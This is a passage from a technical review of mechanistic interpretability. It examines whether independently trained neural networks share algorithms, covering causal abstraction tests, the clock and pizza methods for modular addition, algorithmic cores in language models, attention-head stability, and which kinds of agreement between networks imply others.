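1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables. Here S is the sum of the first two numbers, and the output is S plus the third.
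2. Map part of the network to each variable. We might choose five units in a middle layer and a rule that converts their activations into a value of S.
3. Intervene on both. Given 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm computes S = 3 and returns 6. Given 4, 5 and 7, it computes S = 9. If we rerun it on 1, 2 and 3 but set S to 9, it returns 12. In the network, we copy the activations of the five units from the run on 4, 5 and 7 into the run on 1, 2 and 3.
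4. Compare the outputs, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

If the five units carry the sum of the first two numbers and the rest of the network uses it, the output should be 12. If they carry the sum of the last two numbers, the output should be 13, because the network will add 12 to the original 1. If nothing later in the network uses the five units, the output will stay at 6, even if we can read S from them perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 1 for every variable means the two match in all the interventions tried.

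*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers propose an algorithm before looking for it in the network. There are usually too many possible mappings to try them all, so a method called Distributed Alignment Search adjusts the mapping gradually to improve the match. It also allows several units to represent a variable jointly. Nobody has a systematic way of choosing which algorithms to propose. In the opposite strategy, "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on the task, then work out what the circuit's parts compute.

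Causal abstraction is also a way to compare two networks. If the same algorithm passes the test in both, the networks seem to share it at the chosen level of detail. This inference is much weaker if other algorithms would also pass.

### Several algorithms for one network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, beginning with one that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either holds. These procedures compute the same function but produce different intermediate values.

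Their network had two hidden layers of three units each. They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations. They then proposed two algorithms and searched for mappings. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

In further experiments, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as hidden layers grew from two units to five. The median number of mappings found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

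These counts overstate the problem for anyone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which units carry out the algorithm, so many of the 159 mappings may describe the same algorithm. It is more troubling that both algorithms they proposed for XOR passed the tests perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one response, which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. This is reasonable for a single network, but it helps little in comparing two. If each network appears to implement dozens of algorithms, the two could easily have one in common no matter how they work.

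Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because its circuit had one extra unit. A stricter test might do better. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, whereas interchange intervention accuracy covers only the parts that someone has mapped. They also mention combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. They allow that perhaps no test will give a unique answer, and compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions.

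Another objection is that tiny networks are a special case. XOR has only four possible inputs, ignoring any small amounts of noise added to them, so each variable has to pass only sixteen tests, one for each combination of an original run and a run to copy from. A richer task should rule out more candidates. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as operations were added, up to four. But it rose with the size of the network, and large language models have both more tasks and more units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are toys, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

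The choice of permitted mappings matters here, as it did for representations. If every mapping is allowed, however complicated, the mapping itself can perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, the test then no longer restricts which networks implement an algorithm.

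### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and they prove that the level must be specified. If any level were acceptable, two models that compute the same function would always count as having the same algorithm, because both fit the one-step description "turn the input into the output". One can also build a third model that runs both and averages their identical outputs, and so implements both procedures.

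The method treats two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement them. Nobody can list all those networks, so it samples some by changing parts of each model that do not affect performance on the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then records the activations of these variants and measures how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into another.

Call the models A and B. If they share an interpretation, a variant of A should be as close to a variant of B as to another variant of A. Let p be the proportion of trials in which two variants of A are closer to each other than one of them is to a variant of B, and let q be the same proportion with A and B exchanged. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

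1 − |p + q − 1|.

If the variants are indistinguishable, p and q are both 0.5 and congruity is 1. If each model's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's, p and q are both 1 and congruity is 0. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.3.

The formula also gives a perfect score of 1 when p is 1 and q is 0, which could happen even when the two sets are easy to tell apart. For example, if A's variants formed a tight cluster in the middle of a wide scatter of B's, each variant of B might be closer to A's cluster than to another variant of B. Reporting p and q separately would avoid this problem.

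**Permutation detection.** Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six solutions:

| Solution | Group | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting | Sort the list, take the differences between neighbours and check that they are equal |
| 2 | Sorting | Sort in descending order, add each item's position to it and check that the results are equal |
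| 3 | Sorting | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours and check that the sums are equal |
| 4 | Sorting | Sort and check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Counting | Check whether any two items are equal, add neighbouring results and check that the sums are equal |
| 6 | Counting | Replace each item with the number of smaller items and look for duplicates |

They wrote each solution in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers, then produced 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures (two to six layers). They trained each variant to respond to internal interventions as the original program did. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. The models may still disagree on some lists, since solution 1, taken literally, would accept ten copies of the same number.

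Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The 0.43 average appears to include comparisons of each sorting solution with itself, in which case the average for two different sorting solutions is lower.

The intermediate score makes sense if two algorithms can be partly the same. All four sorting solutions fit the description "sort, then check", but they check in different ways. Alternatively, the models may score as partly alike because each contains a representation of the sorted list. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the models that share a representation also share the step that produces it.

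The second test used indirect-object identification in existing language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes use a consistent circuit that differs from GPT-2's.

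Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by leaving the attention heads in the known circuit unchanged and replacing the outputs of other heads with those from a sentence with the names swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two Pythia models scored higher than expected against a GPT-2 model, and it is unclear why. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers can learn how Pythia-2.8B does this task by studying the much smaller Pythia-160M.

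The scores match the earlier circuit studies, but the method would probably give similar scores if it were only detecting model families. The Pythia models had much the same training and design, and so did the two GPT-2 models. A better test would include two models from different families that use the same algorithm, or two from one family that use different ones. The permutation experiment is stronger in this respect, because variants of one solution had different architectures.

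Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which they had expected to depend mostly on syntax. It was no different from the overall average for articles and prepositions. That overall average is higher than the average for four ways of sorting a list before checking it, so a given score does not mean the same thing in every experiment.

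**What the test assumes.** The method needs a way to change a model without changing its algorithm. Sun and Toneva say that the choice of changes determines the level at which they compare interpretations, so the researcher still chooses the level, though less explicitly. For indirect-object identification, they used circuits that other researchers had found, and for parts of speech they identified the important attention heads in GPT-2 themselves. They point out that identifying individual parts that do not matter is much easier than finding the smallest circuit that does. But individually unimportant parts may matter together, for example if two heads can do the same job.

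The comparison also assumes that if two algorithms differ, their activations differ in ways that no linear map can remove. It further assumes that the sampled variants are representative, but ten altered copies of GPT-2 are a small sample of the networks that could implement its procedure.

Sun and Toneva offer theorems to justify using activations in this way, but these give limited support. One puts an upper limit on the distance between two interpretations. The limit includes a term for how widely the implementations of each interpretation can differ, so for a broad interpretation even identical activations leave a lot of room for disagreement. Another gives a lower limit,

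ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

Here ε is the tolerance within which the two interpretations are equivalent, d is the distance between the models' activations, Δ is a bound on the difference between their outputs, and L measures how strongly activations respond to changes in the circuit. The terms δ₁ and δ₂ are the error bounds in the definition of a representation, which requires linear maps that recover each layer's activations from the model's output, and the output from the activations, to within these bounds.

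Under that definition, two models with similar outputs must also have similar activations. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. Since ε cannot be negative, the lower limit rules nothing out. The case for using congruity to detect different algorithms therefore rests on the experiments, mainly the one with the six known solutions.

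## Whether trained networks learn the same algorithm

Researchers have compared learned algorithms most closely on modular addition, or addition on a clock face. To add two numbers modulo 12, one adds them as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3. Researchers can test a network on every possible input, since a modulus of 59, for example, allows only 3,481 pairs. Mathematicians also know several ways to do the task, so researchers have specific procedures to look for. Finding the same algorithm in different networks would support the universality hypothesis, the informal idea that independently trained networks tend to develop similar internal structures.

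### Adding angles and averaging points

The two main candidates are the clock method and the pizza method. Both begin by placing the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30° apart, so that 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. A network stores a number at angle θ as the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so 10 is stored as (0.5, −0.87) and 5 as (−0.87, 0.5).

The clock method adds the angles. The sum of 300° and 150° is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. Because the network has coordinates instead of angles, it has to use the rule

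cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching rule for sines. This means multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The result is (0, 1), the point at 90° on the circle.

The pizza method averages the two points, which gives (−0.18, −0.18). This point is inside the circle at 225°, which is half the sum of the two angles, 450°. Doubling its angle gives (0, 0.26), which also points to 3 but is much nearer the centre. Doubling always gives the right direction because the average lies either at half the sum of the angles or directly opposite. A network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and the units in these networks can easily produce absolute values.

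Here are the intermediate points for four sums:

| | 10 + 5 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock: after adding the angles | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.5, −0.87) |
| Pizza: average | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: after doubling the angle | (0, 0.26) | (0, 0.97) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The clock method maps 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 to the same point, while the pizza method keeps them apart, even after the doubling. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to its centre, so with only one circle the pizza method gives 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 the same point.

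Both methods then score each possible answer c by how well its position matches the final point. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the clock score is cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza score is this value times |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two inputs move apart. For 10 + 5, 3 scores 0.13 higher than 4 with the clock method, but only 0.03 higher with the pizza method.

Trained networks typically use several circles and add up their scores. A circle of frequency k places the number a at k × a steps from zero, so each circle has the numbers in a different order. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is almost opposite on one circle is usually not almost opposite on another.

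### Clocks and pizzas in trained networks

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported the clock method in a 2023 study of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to answer new ones correctly after much more training. They attributed the multiplication to attention and supported this account by removing parts of the network. Their one-layer transformers used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025).

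Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens when attention cannot do this. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed at a constant value, both with a modulus of 59. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles but differed on two measures.

The first measure was how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, as it should in the pizza method. On a scale where 0 means that distance completely determines the score and 1 means that it has no influence, the fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The second measure compared the effects of small changes to each input. The pizza method uses only the sum of the two points, so changing either point should have the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network and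 33% in the ordinary one.

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%, so a formula for the wrong method can still fit the scores fairly well.

Restoring attention gradually made networks switch quite sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks near the boundary may have combined both methods. The amount of attention thus seemed to determine the algorithm, even though it had no effect on accuracy.

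This comparison covers only networks that place the numbers on circles. The criterion for this was met by 34% of the one-layer transformers and by between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Because the criterion was strict, some of the other networks may have narrowly missed it, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the procedures used by those networks for later work, so the algorithm has not been established for most of the networks they trained.

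They also treated the pattern of output scores, rather than the circuit that produces it, as the defining feature of the pizza method. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the evidence for the doubling step came from listing a layer's outputs for every input. This confirms what the layer computes, but not how it computes it.

### From clocks to permutations

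Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that one can combine and reverse. Another group is the 120 ways to reorder five cards, where combining two means doing one after the other. If networks learn a general procedure for groups, the clock method should be a special case of it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed such a procedure in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In mathematics, where "representation" does not refer to a network's activations, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. For clock arithmetic, these are the rotations of a circle at each frequency. In the proposed procedure, a network converts each element into matrices from irreducible representations, multiplies them and converts the product back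 into an element.

They found this procedure across several groups and architectures, but the networks varied considerably in which irreducible representations they learned, how many, and in what order. They concluded that the evidence favours weak universality, in which networks draw on the same family of features and circuits, and counts against strong universality, in which all networks would learn the same ones.

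*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a different account of networks that combine reorderings of five or six items. Suppose one reordering of five cards moves the second card to fourth place, and the next moves the fourth card to first place. Together they move the second card to first place. Of the 120 possible reorderings, 24 do this, and such a set is called a coset. Further facts of the same kind eliminate more reorderings until only the answer is left. Stander and colleagues found that their networks used cosets to do the task perfectly.

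McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the matrix account, because the networks had learned under identical conditions. But the two accounts may overlap. Stander and colleagues observed that neurons concentrated on a single irreducible representation were also active for specific subgroups, so each description could capture part of what the neurons do. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network fitted two proposed algorithms equally well, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Stander and colleagues also warn that evidence for a circuit's role is usually correlational, and that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

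*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines theoretically whether a network that learns to compose the elements of any finite group learns the group's irreducible representations. If so, this would explain where the network's features come from, but it would not by itself show which of the algorithms that use those features the network has learned.

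### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues tried to unify all these findings, starting from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders after dividing by each of those numbers identify any number below the modulus. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can compute 10 + 5 modulo 12 by working modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. Modulo 3, the sum is 1 + 2 = 0, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. Modulo 4, it is 2 + 1 = 3, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. These two sets are called cosets, and only 3 is in both.

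This does not work for a prime modulus, which has no factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. For example, 10 + 6 = 3 with a modulus of 13. On the circle of frequency 1, the neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4. The circle of frequency 5 has 8 at position 1, 3 at position 2 and 11 at position 3, so the neighbours of 3 are 8 and 11. The sets {2, 3, 4} and {8, 3, 11} share only 3, the correct answer.

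Networks add scores instead of intersecting sets, but the effect is similar. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 3, scores 1 and the next-best answers score 0.89. With both frequencies, 3 scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.69.

How many frequencies does a network need? McCracken and colleagues proved that if m frequencies are random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

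then with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores more than δm below the right one. For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. For n = 3,481, which is 59 squared, seven are enough. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, as does the maximum number of factors in the exact theorem.

The experiments agreed with this. In clock, pizza and plain feed-forward networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve across a wide range of moduli. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with simple wave functions fitted to their activity, accuracy did not fall over a wide range of training settings. Transformers with more than one layer needed a more complicated combination of waves after the first layer. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

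Whether the number of frequencies grows logarithmically depends on the network's architecture and how long it trains. Earlier work had found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding trainable embeddings or another layer greatly reduces the number, but they don't know why. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three two-layer transformers with a modulus of 53, using weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The networks kept adding frequencies long after they had mastered the task, until they approached the maximum of 26. Turning off weight decay after grokking prevented this.

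### One algorithm or a description of several

McCracken and colleagues call the approximate theorem an abstract algorithm. They compare it with breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance from the start. Programmers regard breadth-first search as one algorithm whether the program stores the points in a queue or a linked list.

In an appendix, however, McCracken and colleagues place the unity they found at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why. Every network in these experiments was trained to do modular addition, so all the accurate ones compute the same function, whatever happens inside them. If the unity were only at that level, checking the networks' answers would have been enough to establish it. The approximate theorem also describes how the networks select candidate answers and combine the evidence for them, so it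 would fit better as a coarse description at the algorithmic level. But McCracken and colleagues also say that the circuits diverge below the level of their description, which is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues reported.

There is a good case for calling it one algorithm. The description rules out both a lookup table and the method of adding the numbers in decimal and subtracting n when the sum is too large. It also led to a prediction about the number of frequencies, which a description of the input and output alone could not have provided. The description still held when researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves, which is a stronger test than checking whether graphs of activity look alike.

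The first objection concerns the definition of an approximate coset, which can be any width, up to the whole circle. A neuron whose activity follows a wave is always active on some arc of its circle, so it meets the definition automatically. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple because the definition is so powerful, and that the real empirical claim is that neurons follow waves. They had first expected exact cosets wherever the modulus had factors, and arrived at this definition after finding that networks often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets. The extension to permutation groups relies on Stander and colleagues' networks, and McCracken and colleagues did not examine the many groups between these and the cyclic groups of modular addition.

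The approximate theorem also covers both methods in the worked example, although they pass through different points and have trouble with different sums. If noise disturbed the internal values, the pizza method would tend to fail first on inputs that are nearly opposite, while the clock method would have no such weakness. Predicting these failures requires distinguishing the methods, but the common description is more useful for explaining why about ten frequencies might be enough for a large modulus. Whether the two methods count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail, and only the coarser description supports the claim of universality.

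Some of the same researchers have since argued that the finer difference is also largely an illusion. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the inputs to the first layer of hidden neurons. They modelled the input to each neuron as

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron learns. If φ and φ′ are equal for every neuron on a circle, all those neurons depend on just two quantities, the sum of the cosines and the sum of the sines. These are the coordinates of the pizza average, apart from a factor of two, and they form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons depend on the coordinates of both numbers, which form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case produces the clock's single point on a circle.

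They then examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc like the pizza network's. In hundreds of newly trained networks, ordinary and fixed attention produced almost identical distributions of shifts. A feed-forward network that received the two embeddings side by side learned the torus instead.

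This is strong evidence against describing the ordinary-attention networks as pure clocks. The two designs still differ, since Zhong and colleagues had measured large differences in how their outputs depend on the inputs. Those differences must come from something other than the shape of the points in this layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and put the torus and the disc in the same class, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But this projection discards information, since it sends 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, which are different points on the torus, to the centre of the disc. Treating the two shapes as the same therefore permits a transformation that the next layer could not undo.

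### Shared subspaces in language models

For most of what language models do, nobody has a list of known algorithms to compare them with. Schiffman therefore first looks for a small part of a model's activations that a task depends on, then investigates what that part computes. The matrix H contains a layer's activations, and the matrix J contains the rates at which the relevant outputs change with those activations. A standard decomposition of HJᵀ finds directions in which the activations vary and to which the outputs are sensitive. The leading directions span what Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. The core is sufficient if the model can still perform the task with only the core, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

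The simplest test used a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. The chain had four states, and at each step it stayed in the same state with probability 0.75 or moved to the next with probability 0.25. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict the next state. Each had 64-dimensional activations and a three-dimensional core. All three were right 74.8% of the time, both normally and with only the core. Without the core, they were right between 24% and 26% of the time, where chance is 25%.

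The cores lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space, at angles of about 75° to 90° to each other, but a linear map could match their contents almost exactly. Schiffman also fitted a rule for how the position in the core changes at each step. In all three networks, the rule's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a linear system evolves, were close to those of the Markov chain.

The cores are about as close to perpendicular as we would expect if each run learned its coordinates independently. Two unrelated three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05 on the scale Schiffman uses, and these cores overlapped by about 0.03.

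The eigenvalues are also weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they seem. Suppose a core gives each of the four states its own point, and the four points don't all lie in one plane. Successive points then follow the chain because the data do, and a rule fitted to them will recover the chain's eigenvalues however the network makes its predictions. Random subspaces failed this test, so the cores do differ from them, but the result may show only that all three networks encode the current state cleanly, which would be agreement in representation, up to a change of coordinates.

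For natural language, Schiffman studied subject–verb agreement in six models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Schiffman measured how often a model preferred a plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so chance is 50%. In the late layers of every model, a single direction was enough to keep this figure at 91% or more. Removing the direction lowered the figure to 25% or less, which is below chance, so the remaining activations tended to shift the preference towards the wrong verb. Reversing the direction lowered it to 10% or less. In one example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

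Reversing the direction throughout a longer text made the models write phrases such as "all men is created equal", and the errors also affected verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction. Positions along the direction were correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 across families.

This is good evidence that the models share a causally used feature for grammatical number, but weaker evidence that they share an algorithm for finding the number. In "The key next to the cabinets", the hard part is identifying "key" as the subject even though "cabinets" is nearer to the verb. Two models could identify the subject in different ways and still represent its number along the same direction in later layers.

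Schiffman's work on indirect-object identification, the task about John and Mary, comes closer to testing a procedure. A single core at the end of the sentence was sufficient but not necessary. A pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end, was both sufficient and necessary, and together they had 16 to 143 dimensions. Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the first core to the second. When he replaced the contents of the first core with those from a sentence with the names reversed, each model's own map explained an average of 77% of the resulting change in the second. A map borrowed from another model explained 60% after the two models' activations were aligned, and none when the alignment was shuffled.

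The six models appear to share the same two steps, in the same order, and much of the relation between them. This is compatible with GPT-2 and Pythia models using different circuits for the same task, because different attention heads can carry out each step. As with modular addition, the agreement is clearest when the description leaves out the individual components. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control are not enough to fully describe a mechanism.

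### Attention heads and rotated coordinates

Researchers have built most circuit explanations of language models from attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured whether the same heads reappear when training starts from a different seed. They trained 26 designs similar to GPT-2, with 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each 12-layer one. They recorded how much attention each head gave from every token to every earlier token in 100 prompts. They then found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other copies and averaged the similarities.

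In an eight-layer model, average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and this dip was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match one from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered stability sharply. Training with AdamW, an optimiser with a form of weight decay, improved it. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer.

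Part of the dip in stability in the middle layers may come from how stability is measured. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, while those within a middle layer are more distinct. A close match for a head is easier to find in a layer where all the heads are alike, so high stability in the first layer does not mean that each head has a reproducible role. The low stability in the middle layers is more informative because the heads there have distinct roles.

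The residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, was much more stable than the heads. This fits Schiffman's finding that independently trained models can share a small causal subspace. Several heads might split a computation differently in two runs but together write the same information into the stream.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposes that networks trained with different seeds compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which tracks nested brackets, and from nine copies of Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's activations and applied it to another's, where it reconstructed the activations less accurately than guessing their average. A single fitted rotation brought its accuracy within 2.5 percentage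 points of its accuracy on the copy it was trained on. The rotation was statistically indistinguishable from one chosen at random.

If this is right, it explains why Schiffman's cores were nearly perpendicular but easy to match. But when McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different copies, 98% of their decoder directions already had a reasonably close match before any rotation. He calls this a puzzle, because random rotation of the activations should have rotated those directions as well.

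A rotation also cannot explain the unstable heads. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves attention unchanged, so two runs that differed only by a rotation and the order of their heads would have identical attention patterns. In Bali and colleagues' models, the attention patterns in the middle layers differed between runs. Those models differ from McCann's, but the comparison suggests that a rotation can align the information in two networks without aligning the operations that produce it. McCann's own tests in the small transformer also suggest this. The effects of altering a component in one network predicted the effects in another with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69, well below the standard of 0.99 he had set in advance. He takes this failure as a reason to look for a rotation.

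### From narrow tasks to whole models

Divergence on a narrow task is easier to generalise from than agreement. If networks trained on the same data use different frequencies for modular addition, then training does not always determine the details of an algorithm, and we can't assume that it does for a richer task. Agreement on a simple task may not extend to richer ones, because the simple task may have few efficient solutions. For example, English verbs must match their subjects, so every competent model has to determine the subject's number somewhere, but no similar requirement makes two models plan a journey in the same order.

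A richer task could also narrow the range of possible algorithms, as it did to some extent in Méloux and colleagues' small networks, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one in a large model.

Schiffman's tests require someone to choose a task and an output to measure, and he lists extending them to more tasks as an open problem. For indirect-object identification, the necessary cores took up between 1.6% and 4.8% of the model's dimensions, and agreement there is not evidence about the rest. Bali and colleagues' largest models have 124 million parameters, and McCann says his rotation account still needs testing above 10 billion parameters. The results on language models therefore support claims only about particular variables and short sequences of steps, for the kinds of sentence tested. They do not yet show that two models which answer open-ended questions alike have reasoned in the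 same way.

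## Which kinds of agreement imply which

Two systems that run the same algorithm give the same outputs, as long as the description of the algorithm is complete. "Add up the marks and pass everyone above the threshold" describes two grading programs even if one has a threshold of 40 and the other 50, but they will disagree about a student with 45. Including the threshold in the description rules this out. The inference also covers only inputs on which both systems follow the algorithm, so it does not apply to numbers large enough to make one of two adders overflow. A single difference in output is therefore enough to show that two systems do not share a complete algorithm.

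Whether a shared algorithm implies a shared representation depends on how finely the algorithm is described. Marr's algorithmic level includes the representation, so systems that agree in every detail at that level share a representation by definition. But most claims of a shared algorithm use a coarser description, as causal abstraction does, which requires only that each system has some internal state for each variable. For example, the column adder and the binary adder both add column by column with carries but store numbers differently.

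None of the other inferences holds in general. The column adder and the counting adder produce the same sums and both store numbers in decimal, but they follow different procedures. Shared behaviour therefore does not imply a shared algorithm, even when the systems also share a representation.

That example compares only how the machines store numbers, not every state they pass through. If two networks have identical activations in every layer for every input in some set, then each layer turns the same states into the same states. The networks therefore go through the same steps on those inputs, at least when we describe them layer by layer. A similarity score for one pair of layers is not enough to establish this.

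The answers below are for exact agreement over a stated set of inputs.

| If two systems share | must they also share | Answer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Behaviour | Yes, by definition | The description must be complete and must fit both systems on these inputs |
| Algorithm | Representation | In part | Each has a state for every variable in the description, but the encoding may differ |
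| Representation | Behaviour | No | Yes, if the later layers also compute the same function |
| Representation | Algorithm | No | Yes, layer by layer, if the activations match in every layer |
| Behaviour | Representation | No | Yes, up to certain transformations, for some kinds of network |
| Behaviour | Algorithm | No | Yes, if only one procedure is possible within the systems' limits |
| Behaviour and representation | Algorithm | No | As in the two rows above that end in "Algorithm" |

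### Two networks that copy their input

Two networks can behave identically but represent their inputs differently, as a very small example shows. Each network takes two numbers, passes them through two hidden units and returns them unchanged. The units are linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

The first network uses identity weights, so its hidden units simply hold the two inputs. The second has these weights:

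first layer Q = [[1, 0.9], [0, 0.1]], readout Q⁻¹ = [[1, −9], [0, 10]].

For the input (3, 5), its hidden units take the values 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The readout then returns 7.5 − 9 × 0.5 = 3 and 10 × 0.5 = 5. Because Q⁻¹ undoes Q, the readout returns the original input in every case.

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and they remain so in the first network's hidden layer. In the second network's hidden layer they become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are about 6° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If we add the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1), CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.71. To two decimal places, CKA would be the same if the second network had lost one of its two dimensions. Under a similarity score that is unchanged by any invertible linear map, the two layers would count as identical.

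We can also keep the representation and change the function. If we swap the two rows of the second network's readout, the input (3, 5) still gives hidden values of 7.5 and 0.5, but the output is (5, 3). The old and new networks have the same hidden state for every input, but they give the same output only when the two input numbers are equal. A high similarity score between trained systems need not reflect a shared ability either, since Usama and Chang's untrained language models scored higher on CKA than their trained ones.

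### Robustness to changes in the weights

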